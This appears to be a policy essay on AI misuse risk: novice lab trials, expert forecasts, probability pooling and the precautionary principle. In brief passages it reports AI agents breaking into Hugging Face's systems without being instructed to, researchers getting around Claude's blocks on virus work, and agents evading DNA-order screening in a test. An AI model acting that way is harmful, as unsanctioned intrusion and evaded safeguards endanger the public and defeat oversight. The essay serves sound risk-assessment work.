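Suppose an expert thought "no effect" and "AI doubles the odds" equally likely, and then learned only that the trial found no significant difference. She should still give the doubling about a 40% probability. If the alternative were a tripling, she should give it about 22%. The trial's actual result was nearly a tie, which is somewhat stronger evidence against an effect than the lack of a significant difference alone, but it cannot exclude a moderate effect. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology* claims only "some confidence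 there was not a large effect".

Forecasts made before the trial's results were known help separate what it refuted from what it left open. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the outcome. The median forecast was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would finish. Virologists' forecasts were furthest off, at 30% and 40%, and superforecasters' were closest, at 8% and 16%.

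The trial clearly refuted the idea that a quarter of novices with mid-2025 models would complete all three tasks, so the experts were wrong about how hard the work is. It is less clear whether they were also wrong about how much AI helps compared with the internet. The 95% interval for the ratio of success rates in the main result runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which does not rule out the idea that AI would roughly double novices' success rate.

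### Two readings of the same result

A sceptic can point out that 73 of the 77 people with AI did not finish, even though the models had no safety classifiers, the laboratory was fully equipped and attempts were unlimited. A real attacker would also have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory, join the separate tasks into one project and work with a dangerous organism. On this view, written tests exaggerate the danger because a beginner cannot tell good advice from bad and cannot learn everything from text.

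To conclude from this that the risk is low, the sceptic has to assume that newer models would not do much better and that beginners working alone are the people to worry about. One of the trial's authors, writing for METR, stresses that it directly tested only beginners working alone, and calls for separate studies of whether AI helps teams of experts. Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase*, a Romanian report based on the Guardian's coverage, reports the view of Filippa Lentzos, a biosecurity specialist at King's College London. She says that AI amplifies the expertise that organisations with laboratories and trained staff already have, an effect that a trial of undergraduates does not directly test.

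Experts who are worried about misuse look at why people failed. Researchers from RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that also develops tests of AI, reviewed the participants' chats and notebooks. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports on one of the three core tasks. The original analysis suggested that 56 people in the AI group had planned correctly but only 12 of them had then succeeded in the lab, which looked like a shortage of manual skill. The review found that only 29 of the 56 had used a plan that could have worked. The rest had used plans that could not, often because the models had given wrong advice. Models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes.

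If everyone who requested materials had received good advice, and had then succeeded as often as those 29 did (41%), about 25 of the 77 would have completed this task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, since the people who planned well may also have been better at lab work. It also covers only one of the three tasks, and doesn't show how many internet users would have succeeded with a better plan. People who find this evidence worrying are therefore assuming that correcting a model's errors leads to finished work in the laboratory, which nobody has shown yet.

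It also depends on the small leads in the trial being real. Being ahead at 21 of 22 steps is weaker evidence than it seems, because the steps follow one another and a participant who got ahead early is counted again at each later step.

The two sides also disagree about tacit knowledge, the know-how that people pick up by practice and cannot easily get from a text. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026), by SecureBio scientists, argues that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is a weak defence. The trial partly supports each side. More than half of the internet group learned without a teacher to keep cells alive, which experts had expected to depend heavily on hands-on training, but hardly anyone completed the whole sequence.

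Repeating the trial with newer models would do more to show which reading is right than further argument about the first trial. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a repeat. METR's author wants such trials every six months. The first cost $1.9 million, but he considers the shortage of people able to run one a bigger obstacle than the money. Four leading models came out during the first trial. Medicine has the same problem. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026) reports that the median randomised trial of a language model in medicine tested one released 21 months earlier. A panel that relies only on completed trials will usually describe models that attackers have already replaced.

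### Intent and defences

Evidence about intent comes from a few cases that are hard to interpret. In September 2026 Anthropic reported five cases in which researchers tried to use its chatbot Claude for potentially dangerous work on viruses or toxins. According to Digi24, some found ways around the restrictions after Claude blocked their first requests. One group had allegedly planned experiments to alter a bird flu virus, but legitimate laboratories do similar work to prepare for pandemics. Lianhe Zaobao reports that the users were scientists outside the United States and Anthropic closed their accounts. The cases show that trained people try to use chatbots for such work, but they don't establish that any of the researchers wanted to cause harm.

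In a case in India, police did suspect an intention to harm. They investigated a doctor and others over an alleged plot to make the toxin ricin, for which the suspects are said to have consulted chatbots and AI search tools. It is unclear whether AI contributed anything useful, and ricin does not spread from person to person as a virus can.

Defences beyond the chatbot include the checks that some DNA suppliers run on orders. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that AI agents outperformed the median human expert on a test of evading such checks. The Congressional Research Service cites a warning from NIST, the US standards agency, that current screening tools might miss new AI-designed sequences. These findings concern individual defences under test conditions. No published experiment measures how often a real attacker would get past suppliers, police and intelligence services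 together.

The public record therefore contains no catastrophe by this route, or anything close to one. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* also finds no public evidence that an AI agent has started a biological weapons project on its own or released a pathogen. This is some reassurance, but successful biological attacks are so rare that a few years without one would be likely even if AI had doubled the risk.

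### What forecasters make of it

Since no experiment covers the whole chain, researchers have asked experts to estimate the end result. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study, 46 biology and biosecurity experts and 22 superforecasters estimated the probability that people would cause, by accident or attack, an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a written troubleshooting test. Most participants expected AI to do this after 2030, but the institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had already done it by April 2025.

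Parry and colleagues surveyed a different group of forecasters later in 2025, after models had reached that level, and the group's median estimate for a similar outbreak was still 0.3%. The first study's 1.5% is therefore not a reliable guide to what experts now estimate. Some respondents in that study may have pictured a world in which AI had advanced in many other ways by the time it passed the test.

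The experts in the study also considered a world in which AI allows half of all non-experts to make a live influenza virus. Their median estimate of the risk was 1.25%, slightly below the 1.5% for AI passing a written test. The influenza scenario is plainly more dangerous, so the gap is probably noise. Safeguards had a much larger effect. The estimate fell to 0.4% if companies kept their best models closed and protected them against attempts to bypass the safeguards, and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. In the experts' judgement, these measures would remove about nine tenths of the risk added by AI, but nobody has measured the reduction.

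The novice trial changed forecasts only a little. Of the 65 forecasters who answered Parry and colleagues' follow-up survey, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 kept it and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. In the first survey, the middle half of the answers ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. That range narrowed noticeably after people saw the results and each other's forecasts. This is more encouraging for panels than the outcome of the months of discussion described in the previous section, though some of the narrowing may have come from people moving towards the group's view rather than responding to the evidence.

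Parry and colleagues also asked what results from a future trial would change people's minds. If 25% of the AI group and 5% of the internet group completed the core tasks, the median estimate of outbreak risk would rise to 0.7%. If half of participants succeeded, it would rise to 1.3%. A fivefold increase in novices' success would therefore raise the estimated risk only a little more than twofold. Both estimates fit a simple model in which about a third of the risk grows in proportion to novices' success and the rest comes from other sources, such as laboratory accidents and skilled groups. Medians don't add up exactly like this, so the third is only a rough guide, but it suggests that even a striking result from a second trial would settle only part of the dispute.

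### Why the cyber evidence grew faster

The closest cyber counterpart to the novice trial gave a similar result. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that RAND ran for AISI between September 2025 and January 2026 with 157 people, half of whom had AI. AI mostly had no statistically significant effect on whether people completed a whole attack, and almost nobody finished the harder attacks with or without it. On the easiest attack, AI raised completion by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among people with technical training. It helped novices most with the first questions, which may mean that AI encourages more people to start. The models had their safeguards in place this time, and half of the AI users had requests refused.

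Further evidence makes cyber misuse look less uncertain than biological misuse, because a model can carry out a cyberattack itself and researchers can test this without involving a novice. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, was the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports later AISI tests in which the best model succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts. That model also completed a simulated attack on industrial controls, which no model had done before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

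AISI also tracks the length of cyber tasks that models can finish alone, measured by how long a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months. Two newer models then substantially exceeded both trends, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing*.

The simulated networks had no defenders watching them, and the models were not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI therefore says it cannot be sure that Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 partly fills this gap in the evidence, because AI agents got into a real company's systems. Nobody had told them to attack the company, so the incident is evidence about capability and failed defences but not about criminal intent. Aguirre and colleagues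 note that the first real cases of deliberate misuse had already occurred.

Evidence on cyber misuse has accumulated while biological misuse has stayed largely conjectural, partly because cyber misuse is easier to observe. Researchers can rehearse an entire cyberattack on a closed network, repeat it cheaply and test each new model within weeks. A biology team has to stop well short of a weapon, use harmless substitutes and wait for cells to grow. Real cyberattacks are also common and leave traces in computer logs, and investigators can learn from small ones. A biological attack might leave no public evidence until it succeeded. A panel should therefore not treat the difference in evidence as a measure of which hazard is more dangerous.

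Even for cyber, there is no recorded catastrophe yet. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, examined the public evidence on Mythos after sceptics accused Anthropic of exaggerating. Some sceptics had pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests, and that GPT-5.5's launch led to no disaster. This is a fair objection to predictions of immediate disaster, but a weaker one to the claim that AI has made serious attacks more likely, because even a 10% yearly risk would usually produce no such attack in the first few months.

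## Can split expert opinion be combined into one estimate?

Experts who disagree can always produce a single number, but that number depends heavily on the formula they choose. Suppose a panel of twelve has agreed on a definition of catastrophe and a period. Six sceptics put the probability at 0.1%, and six worried members put it at 10%. Any real panel would be less tidy, but the hundredfold gap is realistic. In Parry and colleagues' first survey, even the middle half of the forecasters' estimates spanned a factor of 200.

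### Two averages that differ fivefold

The simplest method is to add up the probabilities and divide by the number of members, which statisticians call linear pooling:

pooled probability = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p₁₂) ÷ 12 = (6 × 0.1% + 6 × 10%) ÷ 12 = 5.05%

The main alternative works with odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, o = p ÷ (1 − p), so 0.1% means odds of 1 to 999 and 10% means odds of 1 to 9. The geometric mean of the odds is the twelfth root of their product:

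pooled odds = (o₁ × o₂ × … × o₁₂)^(1/12) = √(1/999 × 1/9) ≈ 1/94.8

Odds of 1 to 94.8 correspond to a probability of about 1.04%. This method also goes by the names geometric and logarithmic pooling.

The first formula measures the gap between the camps in percentage points, and the second measures it in ratios. 1% is halfway by ratio, since it is ten times the sceptics' figure and a tenth of the worried members'. If the sceptics lowered their estimate a thousandfold, to one in a million, the average would fall only from 5.05% to 5.00%, but the geometric mean would fall from 1% to 0.03%. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) presents this as a strength of the geometric mean, because it gives weight to experts' low probabilities. It also gives every member a veto, since a single estimate of zero makes the combined estimate zero.

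The median does not help here. The two middle estimates come from opposite camps, so by convention the median is their average, which is also 5.05%. If a single worried member became a sceptic, the median would drop to 0.1%.

### What each formula assumes

Averaging is correct when exactly one of several alternatives holds and each expert describes one of them, as Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026) show in *Every pooling rule has its world*. Their example is a question about "Cambridge", which could mean the English city or the American one. If a claim has a 30% chance of being true of one city and an 80% chance of being true of the other, and both readings are equally likely, the overall probability is 55%. Likewise, 5.05% is the right figure for a government that thinks the panel's camps are equally likely to have the right picture of the world. The essay *Average probabilities, not log odds*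 discusses a very similar case, in which someone hears 1% from one expert and 10% from another and has no idea whom to trust.

The case for the geometric mean is strongest when everyone has seen the same evidence but interprets it differently. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, point to what happens when new evidence arrives. Suppose a test gives a result that is ten times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it is not. The sceptics should then move to about 1% and the worried members to about 53%, for an average of 26.8%. But if the panel averaged first, to 5.05%, and then updated, it would reach 34.7%. The geometric mean gives 9.5% in either order. With the average, a company could influence the panel's figure by choosing when to release a test result.

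Neither formula suits members who each hold separate evidence. Dietrich and List argue that if twelve experts all reach 90% from different private evidence, the group's estimate should be above 90%, because together they know more than any one of them. The correct method is then multiplication, which starts from an initial probability that all members share and combines the shifts away from it that each member's evidence produced.

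| Method | Result for the panel | When it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 5.05% | One camp is right and nobody can tell which |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.04% | Members share their evidence but interpret it differently |
| Multiplication, starting from 0.5% | 97% | Each member has separate evidence |
| Multiplication, starting from 1% | 1.7% | The same |
| Multiplication, starting from 2% | Below 0.001% | The same |

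Multiplication gives such extreme results because it counts any imbalance between the two camps six times. A panel on AI misuse should avoid multiplication, since its members have mostly read the same few published studies. They will also have some private evidence from their own laboratories or from work inside companies, so the panel falls between the cases for which these formulas are exact.

*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* reports that logarithmic pooling typically beats averaging on real data. Pooled forecasts in tournaments have also scored better when the organisers moved the odds further from even, which forecasters call extremizing. Tammet and colleagues cite this result, but a panel on catastrophes should be careful with it. Multiplying the logarithm of the panel's pooled odds by 1.5 would cut 1.04% to 0.11%, close to the sceptics' figure. The adjustment treats 50% as the natural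 starting point, which makes little sense for an event that everyone considers unlikely.

Tests of forecasting accuracy can also miss differences between formulas for combining estimates. Tammet and colleagues prove that, for two sources, the average, the geometric mean and simple multiplication always fall on the same side of 50%, so they score equally on a test that only checks whether the combined forecast was on the correct side. But governments may want to act when the probability of a catastrophe is 1% or 5%, and at those levels the formulas can lead to opposite decisions.

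### Weighting experts by their record

Both averages weight the twelve members equally. Roger Cooke's classical model gives more weight to experts who do better on questions whose answers the organisers can check. According to *Expert Elicitation*, these calibration questions come from the experts' own field, and experts answer them together with the questions the panel cares about.

For each question, an expert usually gives a middle estimate and a range that she is 90% sure contains the truth. *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*, by Hanea and Nane, describes two scores that together determine the expert's weight. The calibration score measures whether the truth falls within her ranges as often as it should, and the information score rewards narrow ranges. An expert whose 90% ranges contain the truth on only five of ten questions would get almost no weight, because a well-calibrated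 expert would do that badly about once in 600 attempts.

Catastrophes provide almost no calibration questions. The sceptics give a 99.9% chance that the panel's period will pass without one, and the worried members give 90%, so a quiet period would favour the sceptics by only 1.11 to 1. It would take 29 quiet periods in a row to favour them by 20 to 1. A single catastrophe would favour the worried members by 100 to 1, but by then the advice would be too late.

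A panel could instead weight its members by their accuracy on near-term questions, but this may not favor either camp. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored participants in the 2022 tournament on 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025, and found superforecasters and subject experts about equally accurate overall. A summary by the Forecasting Research Institute, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, reports that accuracy on these questions did not correlate with beliefs about existential risk. Weights based on such a record would probably leave the imaginary panel split close to six against six.

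The choice of questions could also favour one side. Many of the tournament's questions concerned unlikely events that did not occur or trends that continued, and simple algorithms did well on them. A panel that tested its members on such questions would reward people who expect little to happen, whether or not they understand the danger. Performance weights are more useful for intermediate questions, such as how many novices will complete a laboratory task with next year's models, because the answers are known soon and bear directly on the dispute.

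### What discussion adds, and what it can distort

Discussion, including the anonymous rounds of a Delphi study, lets members share evidence that only some of them had. A virologist who knows from her own work that a laboratory step often fails can explain why, and the others can take it into account. Once everyone has the same information, there is less reason to multiply and more reason to average. Discussion also reveals when members have unknowingly answered different questions, and anonymity makes it easier for a junior member to contradict a famous one.

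But people who see the group's answer may also move towards it just to agree. Suppose every panel member moves halfway towards the group without learning anything. If they move halfway in percentage points, to 2.6% and 7.5%, the average stays at 5.05%, but the geometric mean rises from 1.04% to 4.4%. If they think in ratios and move to 0.32% and 3.3%, the geometric mean stays the same and the average falls to 1.8%. Conformity alone can therefore change the pooled figure severalfold, and it makes the panel look more united than the evidence warrants.

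Keeping the first-round answers lets readers see how far members moved, and asking each member which argument changed her mind helps to distinguish members who learned something from those who conformed. Organisers can also reward members for giving good reasons. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the tournament gave participants incentives to write explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

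### Should equally informed experts move towards each other?

Some disagreement will remain even after a good discussion. Philosophers have argued for years about what two people should do when they still disagree and are peers, meaning they have the same evidence and are equally good at judging it.

In a well-known example from David Christensen, two friends with equally good records at mental arithmetic work out each person's share of a restaurant bill. One gets $43 and the other $45. Most people think both should become much less confident, and that neither may assume the other made the mistake. Christensen and Adam Elga defend this conciliatory view for disagreements between peers in general. On Elga's version, a member should give a peer's opinion the same weight as her own. A sceptic who learns that six peers reached 10% would have to raise her estimate, and the worried members would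 have to lower theirs.

Others hold that an expert may sometimes stand firm. Thomas Kelly argues that what someone should believe depends on what the original evidence supports as well as on a peer's disagreement. If the sceptics have read the studies correctly and the worried members have misread them, it seems odd to require both groups to move equally far. But both groups think they have read the studies correctly. A conciliatory philosopher will reply that a sceptic cannot use her disputed reading to show that her colleague made the mistake.

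For a panel, the main question is whether its members are peers. The two friends know how well each other has worked out restaurant bills in the past, but nobody has a track record of predicting catastrophes. The camps also disagree about many connected questions, such as how fast AI will improve and whether defences will hold. Elga accepts that people in such disputes may have reason not to regard each other as peers, which makes his view much less demanding in practice. But a member who keeps her estimate for this reason should be able to say what her colleagues are getting wrong, not just that they seem alarmist or complacent.

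If the conciliatory view is right, members should come to share an estimate, and the panel can present it as their belief. They still have to choose the figure, and 5.05% and 1.04% are both candidates. If members may stand firm, a pooled figure is only a compromise, which Dietrich and List describe as an opinion that people adopt when acting for the group while keeping their own. Nobody on the imaginary panel believes 5.05%, so a report that presents it as the panel's belief would mislead readers.

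Martini and Sprenger (2015), in *Opinion Aggregation and Individual Expertise*, survey other models of group judgement, in which members revise their beliefs according to how much they respect one another. Suppose that in each round of revision the sceptics give 10% of the weight to the worried members' view, while the worried members give 20% to the sceptics' view. They will all eventually settle at 3.4%, below the plain average. The less a camp listens, the more it influences the result, which is a poor reason to prefer its answer.

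### Voting on the steps of an argument

A panel that distrusts numerical estimates may prefer to vote, but majority votes can contradict each other. Suppose three members agree that the risk is serious if and only if AI gives novices real uplift and attackers can get past the safeguards.

| Member | Does AI give real uplift? | Can attackers get past the safeguards? | Is the risk serious? |
|---|---|---|---|
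| Biologist | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Engineer | Yes | No | No |
| Economist | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each member is consistent, but a majority accepts each premise and a majority also rejects the conclusion that follows from them. The panel will report a serious risk if it votes on the premises and draws the conclusion from them, but no serious risk if it votes on the conclusion directly. So whoever chooses what the panel votes on may decide the outcome.

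The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that no voting method, majority or otherwise, can guarantee complete and consistent group judgements if it must accept every consistent combination of individual views, treat all members alike and treat all propositions alike. A panel has to give up one of these conditions. For example, it can vote on the premises and derive its conclusion from the results, accepting that most members may reject that conclusion.

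Pooling probabilities creates a similar problem. In the previous section, the risk of an AI-assisted attack was the product of five steps. Suppose the sceptics put each step at about 25%, which gives 0.1% overall, and the worried members put each at about 63%, which gives 10%. Averaging the two overall estimates gives 5.05%. Averaging the estimates for each step gives 44%, and multiplying the five averages gives 1.7%. The second calculation mixes the sceptics' view of one step with the worried members' view of the next, a combination that nobody on the panel holds. Dietrich and List have developed a premise-based approach, in which a group first pools its probabilities for the basic claims. A panel that uses it should expect a different answer than if it pooled its probabilities for the conclusion.

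Even complete agreement can be misleading. Suppose one member sees an 80% chance of getting access to a capable model and a 10% chance of succeeding at the laboratory work, while another sees the reverse. Both put the chance of completing the two steps at 8%, but averaging their estimates for each step gives 45% and 45%, or about 20% for both together. Economists call agreement that rests on contradictory reasons "spurious unanimity". A panel can detect it only if members give their reasoning along with their final figures.

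### Keeping a range instead of one number

The panel could also keep the estimates as a set instead of combining them. The survey *Opinion Pooling* treats this as a form of pooling, called imprecise probabilities. The group then asserts only what is true on every member's estimate. The imaginary panel can say only that the probability is between 0.1% and 10%.

A single number also doesn't show how well founded it is. Hill (2019), in *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Decision Making*, compares two urns of black and white balls. Someone has drawn from one a million times, and half the draws were black. Nobody knows anything about the other. Most people would put the chance of drawing black at 50% for both, but would rather bet on the first. In the same way, 5.05% from a split panel is a weaker basis for a decision than 5.05% from long accident records, although the standard theory of rational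 choice treats the two alike.

A government that receives a range still has to decide what to do. Suppose a catastrophe would cost 1,000 units, and a measure that costs 10 units would halve its probability. The table shows the expected result under each estimate.

| Probability of catastrophe | Without the measure | With the measure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (sceptics) | −1 | −10.5 |
| 1.04% (geometric mean) | −10.4 | −15.2 |
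| 5.05% (average) | −50.5 | −35.3 |
| 10% (worried members) | −100 | −60 |

The measure is worth its cost only if the probability is above 2%, a break-even point that the next section explains. The average is above 2% and the geometric mean is below it, so the measure is justified if the average is used but not if the geometric mean is.

Maximin expected utility, a decision rule that uses the whole range, chooses the option whose worst expected result is least bad. Here the worst expected results are −100 without the measure and −60 with it, so under this rule the government should adopt the measure. A unanimity rule, which Hill also discusses, ranks one option above another only if it does better under every probability in the set. Neither option does for this panel, so the rule does not rank them and the government has to decide in some other way, perhaps by leaving things as they are.

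#### Hill's confidence-based rule

Hill, an economist and philosopher at the business school HEC Paris, objects that ordinary maximin uses the same range for a bet of one dollar as for a bet of a billion. He proposes that the higher the stakes, the more confident people should be in a belief before they rely on it. His method therefore uses several ranges, each inside the next. The group is more confident in the wider ranges, though they are less precise, so it relies on them when the stakes are higher.

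On the panel, suppose the sceptics concede that the probability could be as high as 1.5%, and the worried members concede that it could be as low as 0.5%. All twelve can then accept a range of 0.5% to 1.5% as a tentative compromise. A range of 0.1% to 10% covers all their best estimates, and a range of 0.01% to 30% covers every probability that any of them takes seriously. The next table applies maximin to each range, with the same measure.

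| Confidence required | Range | Worst result without the measure | Worst result with it | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.5% to 1.5% | −15 | −17.5 | No measure |
| Medium | 0.1% to 10% | −100 | −60 | Measure |
| High | 0.01% to 30% | −300 | −160 | Measure |

A hospital considering extra protective equipment might face the same ratio of cost to benefit on a tiny scale. With so little at stake, it could rely on the narrow range and decline to buy. A government facing the full loss should use a wider range and adopt the measure, even though both have the same report.

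The rule also divides the work between experts and policymakers. Experts report how confident they are in each range, and policymakers decide how much confidence the decision requires. Under ordinary maximin, a panel that reports a wide range may be very uncertain or merely cautious, and readers cannot tell which. This is a serious defect for a body whose mandate is to assess but not to recommend, because readers could mistake its attitude to risk for evidence.

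According to Hill, experts would not have to put a number on their confidence, only make comparisons, such as being more confident that the probability is above 0.01% than that it is below 10%. Climate scientists already publish something similar. Hill (2025), in *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Policy Making*, cites the IPCC's statements about how much the planet would eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubled. The IPCC has high confidence that the warming is likely to be 2.5 to 4°C, but only medium confidence that it is very likely to be below 5°C.

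Combining twelve people's ranges into one range for the group is harder than the example suggests. Hill's *Confidence, Consensus and Aggregation* proposes a method that respects agreements members reach through compromise and avoids spurious unanimity. The averages described above are much easier to calculate and explain, and a panel with a few months to write its report may not manage anything more elaborate.

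Defenders of single probabilities commonly object to all such rules because people who depart from the laws of probability can be led into a series of bets they are certain to lose. Hill replies that this argument requires everyone to name one price at which they would both buy and sell a bet, and that people can reasonably set a lower price for buying than for selling. If they do, his rule also avoids certain losses. Critics also argue that rules like his can lead to inconsistent plans when people make a series of decisions. Hill accepts that this debate continues, but thinks the failure of single probabilities under severe uncertainty matters more.

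#### Does the most extreme member decide?

Maximin depends only on the worst case, so the number of members who believe in it makes no difference. Suppose eleven of the twelve were sceptics and one put the probability at 10%. The average would be 0.9% and the geometric mean 0.15%, and both would count against the measure. Maximin would still favour it, as it did for the evenly split panel. A member who wanted the measure could therefore secure it by exaggerating the risk.

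Hill answers that his rule requires less caution when less is at stake. This works well for the hospital, but the objection is strongest for a catastrophe, where his answer helps least because the stakes are highest and the range is widest.

A better reply is that the panel and the policymaker do different work. The panel can include a lone estimate in only the widest range, so that it affects the decision only if the policymaker asks for that much confidence. In that case the policymaker, who answers to voters, has chosen to be that cautious and can see that the decision depends on one expert. The panel can also require evidence for an estimate before including it in any range, which makes exaggeration harder.

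A policymaker could also split the weight between the worst case and the best case. With eleven sceptics and one worried member, the policymaker would still choose the measure if the worst case received more than about 19% of the weight. This approach therefore limits the lone member's influence only if the policymaker sets the weight below that level.

The extreme member can also be an opponent of precaution. Suppose a sceptic gave the measure itself a 10% chance of causing an equally large loss, perhaps by delaying defences against natural pandemics. Her expected result with the measure would be −110.5, worse than the −100 that the worried members expect without it. A panel using maximin would then reject the measure because of one opponent's estimate. A panel that applies the rule therefore has to look for worst cases on both sides. If it examines only the dangers of AI, the rule will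 seem more favourable to restrictions than it is.

Even with these replies, maximin gives a lot of power to whoever appoints the panel. Suppose the original panel gained a thirteenth member who put the probability at 30%. The average would rise only from 5.05% to 7%, but under maximin that one appointment would justify a measure ten times as expensive, which none of the first twelve members would have supported.

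## When does contested evidence justify precaution?

Governments often act against unproven dangers, and they usually defend this with the precautionary principle. Roughly, the principle permits or requires protective measures before scientists have established that a threat is real. It comes from environmental law, and its supporters have never agreed on a single wording. Different versions can call for different decisions on the same evidence, so the wording matters to a panel like the imaginary one in the previous section, where six sceptics put the probability of a catastrophe at 0.1% and six worried members put it at 10%.

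### Three versions of the principle

The mildest version of the precautionary principle appears in the *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, which governments adopted at a UN conference in 1992. Under Principle 15, a government that faces a threat of serious or irreversible damage may not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. The government can still reject a measure because it costs too much or would not work, but not merely because scientists disagree about the danger.

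The *Wingspread Statement*, which a group of academics and environmental advocates issued in 1998, is a stronger version of the precautionary principle. It calls for precautionary measures whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, even if researchers have not fully established cause and effect. It sets no limit on what a measure may cost, but it does say that decision-makers should examine every alternative, including no action.

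They also wanted whoever proposes an activity to bear the burden of proof. For AI, this would mean that a developer has to show that a model is acceptably safe, whereas normally a regulator has to show that it is dangerous. The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) notes that many countries already put this burden on producers of drugs, pesticides and food additives, which need approval before sale. The Commission accepts that a government may do the same in other specific cases, but not as a general rule.

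The policy implications of the laboratory trial of 153 novices depend on who bears the burden of proof. The trial found no significant effect, which helps the developer if a regulator must prove harm. But it could not exclude a doubling of novices' success rate, so it does not help a developer who must prove safety. Under the Rio wording, the trial does not settle the matter, because a lack of proof is no excuse for delay but does not show that any particular measure is cost-effective.

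Nobody can prove that a general-purpose technology is completely safe, so a rule that required such proof would forbid almost everything, including many precautions. A filter that blocks questions about viruses may delay a vaccine developer, and a ban on a model that finds software flaws also takes it away from the people who repair them. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein's best-known objection to the precautionary principle is that precautions create risks of their own. But in *Reconstructing the Precautionary Principle* (2012), he also tries to save a version of the principle, starting with catastrophic risks. His objection rules out demanding zero risk, but governments still have to decide which risks to accept.

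### The European Commission's conditions

The European Commission tried to turn the precautionary principle into a procedure. Officials may invoke it only after someone has identified a potentially dangerous effect and scientists have evaluated that effect as fully as they can but still cannot determine the risk. Any measure they take must meet several conditions.

| Condition | What the Commission asks for | What it could mean for AI misuse |
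|---|---|---|
| Proportionality | A measure that fits the chosen level of protection and does not aim at zero risk | Considering a narrow filter before a ban |
| Non-discrimination | Like treatment of like cases | The same rules for equally capable models, whoever built them |
| Consistency | Measures similar to those in comparable fields where the data are complete | No tighter control of AI than of other tools that help an attacker as much |
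| Costs and benefits | A comparison of acting and not acting, including non-economic effects | Counting delayed research as a cost |
| Review | Re-examination as the science develops | New tests when more capable models appear |
| Responsibility for evidence | Someone whose job is to produce the missing data | A duty on developers to test, or to give testers access |

Experts argue so much about uplift, meaning the help an AI system adds to what people can already get elsewhere, because a government's precautions should be consistent. A government that lets libraries lend virology textbooks can hardly object to a chatbot that only repeats them. It has a better case for restricting a chatbot that also corrects a beginner's mistakes, because a textbook cannot do that.

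The review condition is weaker than it looks. Under the Commission's guidelines, a provisional measure has no end date and stays in force as long as the evidence remains inconclusive and the risk seems too high to impose on society. For AI misuse, the evidence could remain inconclusive indefinitely, because the question must be reconsidered with each new model and a laboratory trial takes longer than a model stays current. A sceptic can fairly object that such a measure is provisional in name only unless somebody says in advance which result would end it. The Commission responds by tying precaution to research. Discussing the trade rules on food safety, it writes that governments should not be able to use tight budgets or political priorities to excuse excessive delays in getting results.

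Under the Commission's guidelines, decision-makers should also take due account of a minority scientific view, provided the minority is credible and reputable. In a footnote, the Commission cites a World Trade Organization appeal ruling on hormones, which held that disagreement among qualified scientists may itself be a sign of scientific uncertainty. So a government could invoke the principle even if only two of the twelve panel members were worried.

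The Commission calls the choice of an acceptable risk "eminently political" and adds that the right response may be to do nothing, so the minority does not get to decide. *Justifying the Precautionary Principle as a political principle*, by Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar, defends a similar view in philosophy. It grounds precaution in what contemporary societies wish to avoid and does not treat it as a moral rule that binds everyone.

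It is legally unclear whether the precautionary principle covers AI. The Commission wrote about the environment and the health of people, animals and plants, which would include an engineered epidemic but may not include an attack on a bank. Amodio, in *A Post-Normal Science Framework for Rethinking EU AI Governance*, points out that the EU's top court treats precaution as a general principle of EU law, but that institutions apply it unevenly and digital rules usually come after the technology. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), an article in the Michigan Journal of International Law, goes further than current practice and argues that states have an international obligation to regulate AI because of the existential threat that many experts see.

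Critics would rather not apply the precautionary principle to AI. *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024), from the American free-market think tank AEI, argues that frameworks based on precaution suit older data-driven systems but are a poor fit for models such as ChatGPT. It recommends rules for specific applications instead. That could work for a medical chatbot, because a health regulator can see who sells it and who uses it. It works less well for catastrophic misuse, because attackers do not tell regulators how they are using a model.

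### When should the worst case decide?

The Commission's conditions do not determine how much weight a government should give to the worst outcome. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed an answer in 2006 using the maximin rule, which selects the option whose worst result is least bad. In his example, you either get $100 or get shot under option A, and either get $50 or get a slap on the wrist under option B. B is the better choice if you know nothing about the odds, but you might prefer A if you knew that the chance of being shot was one in ten million.

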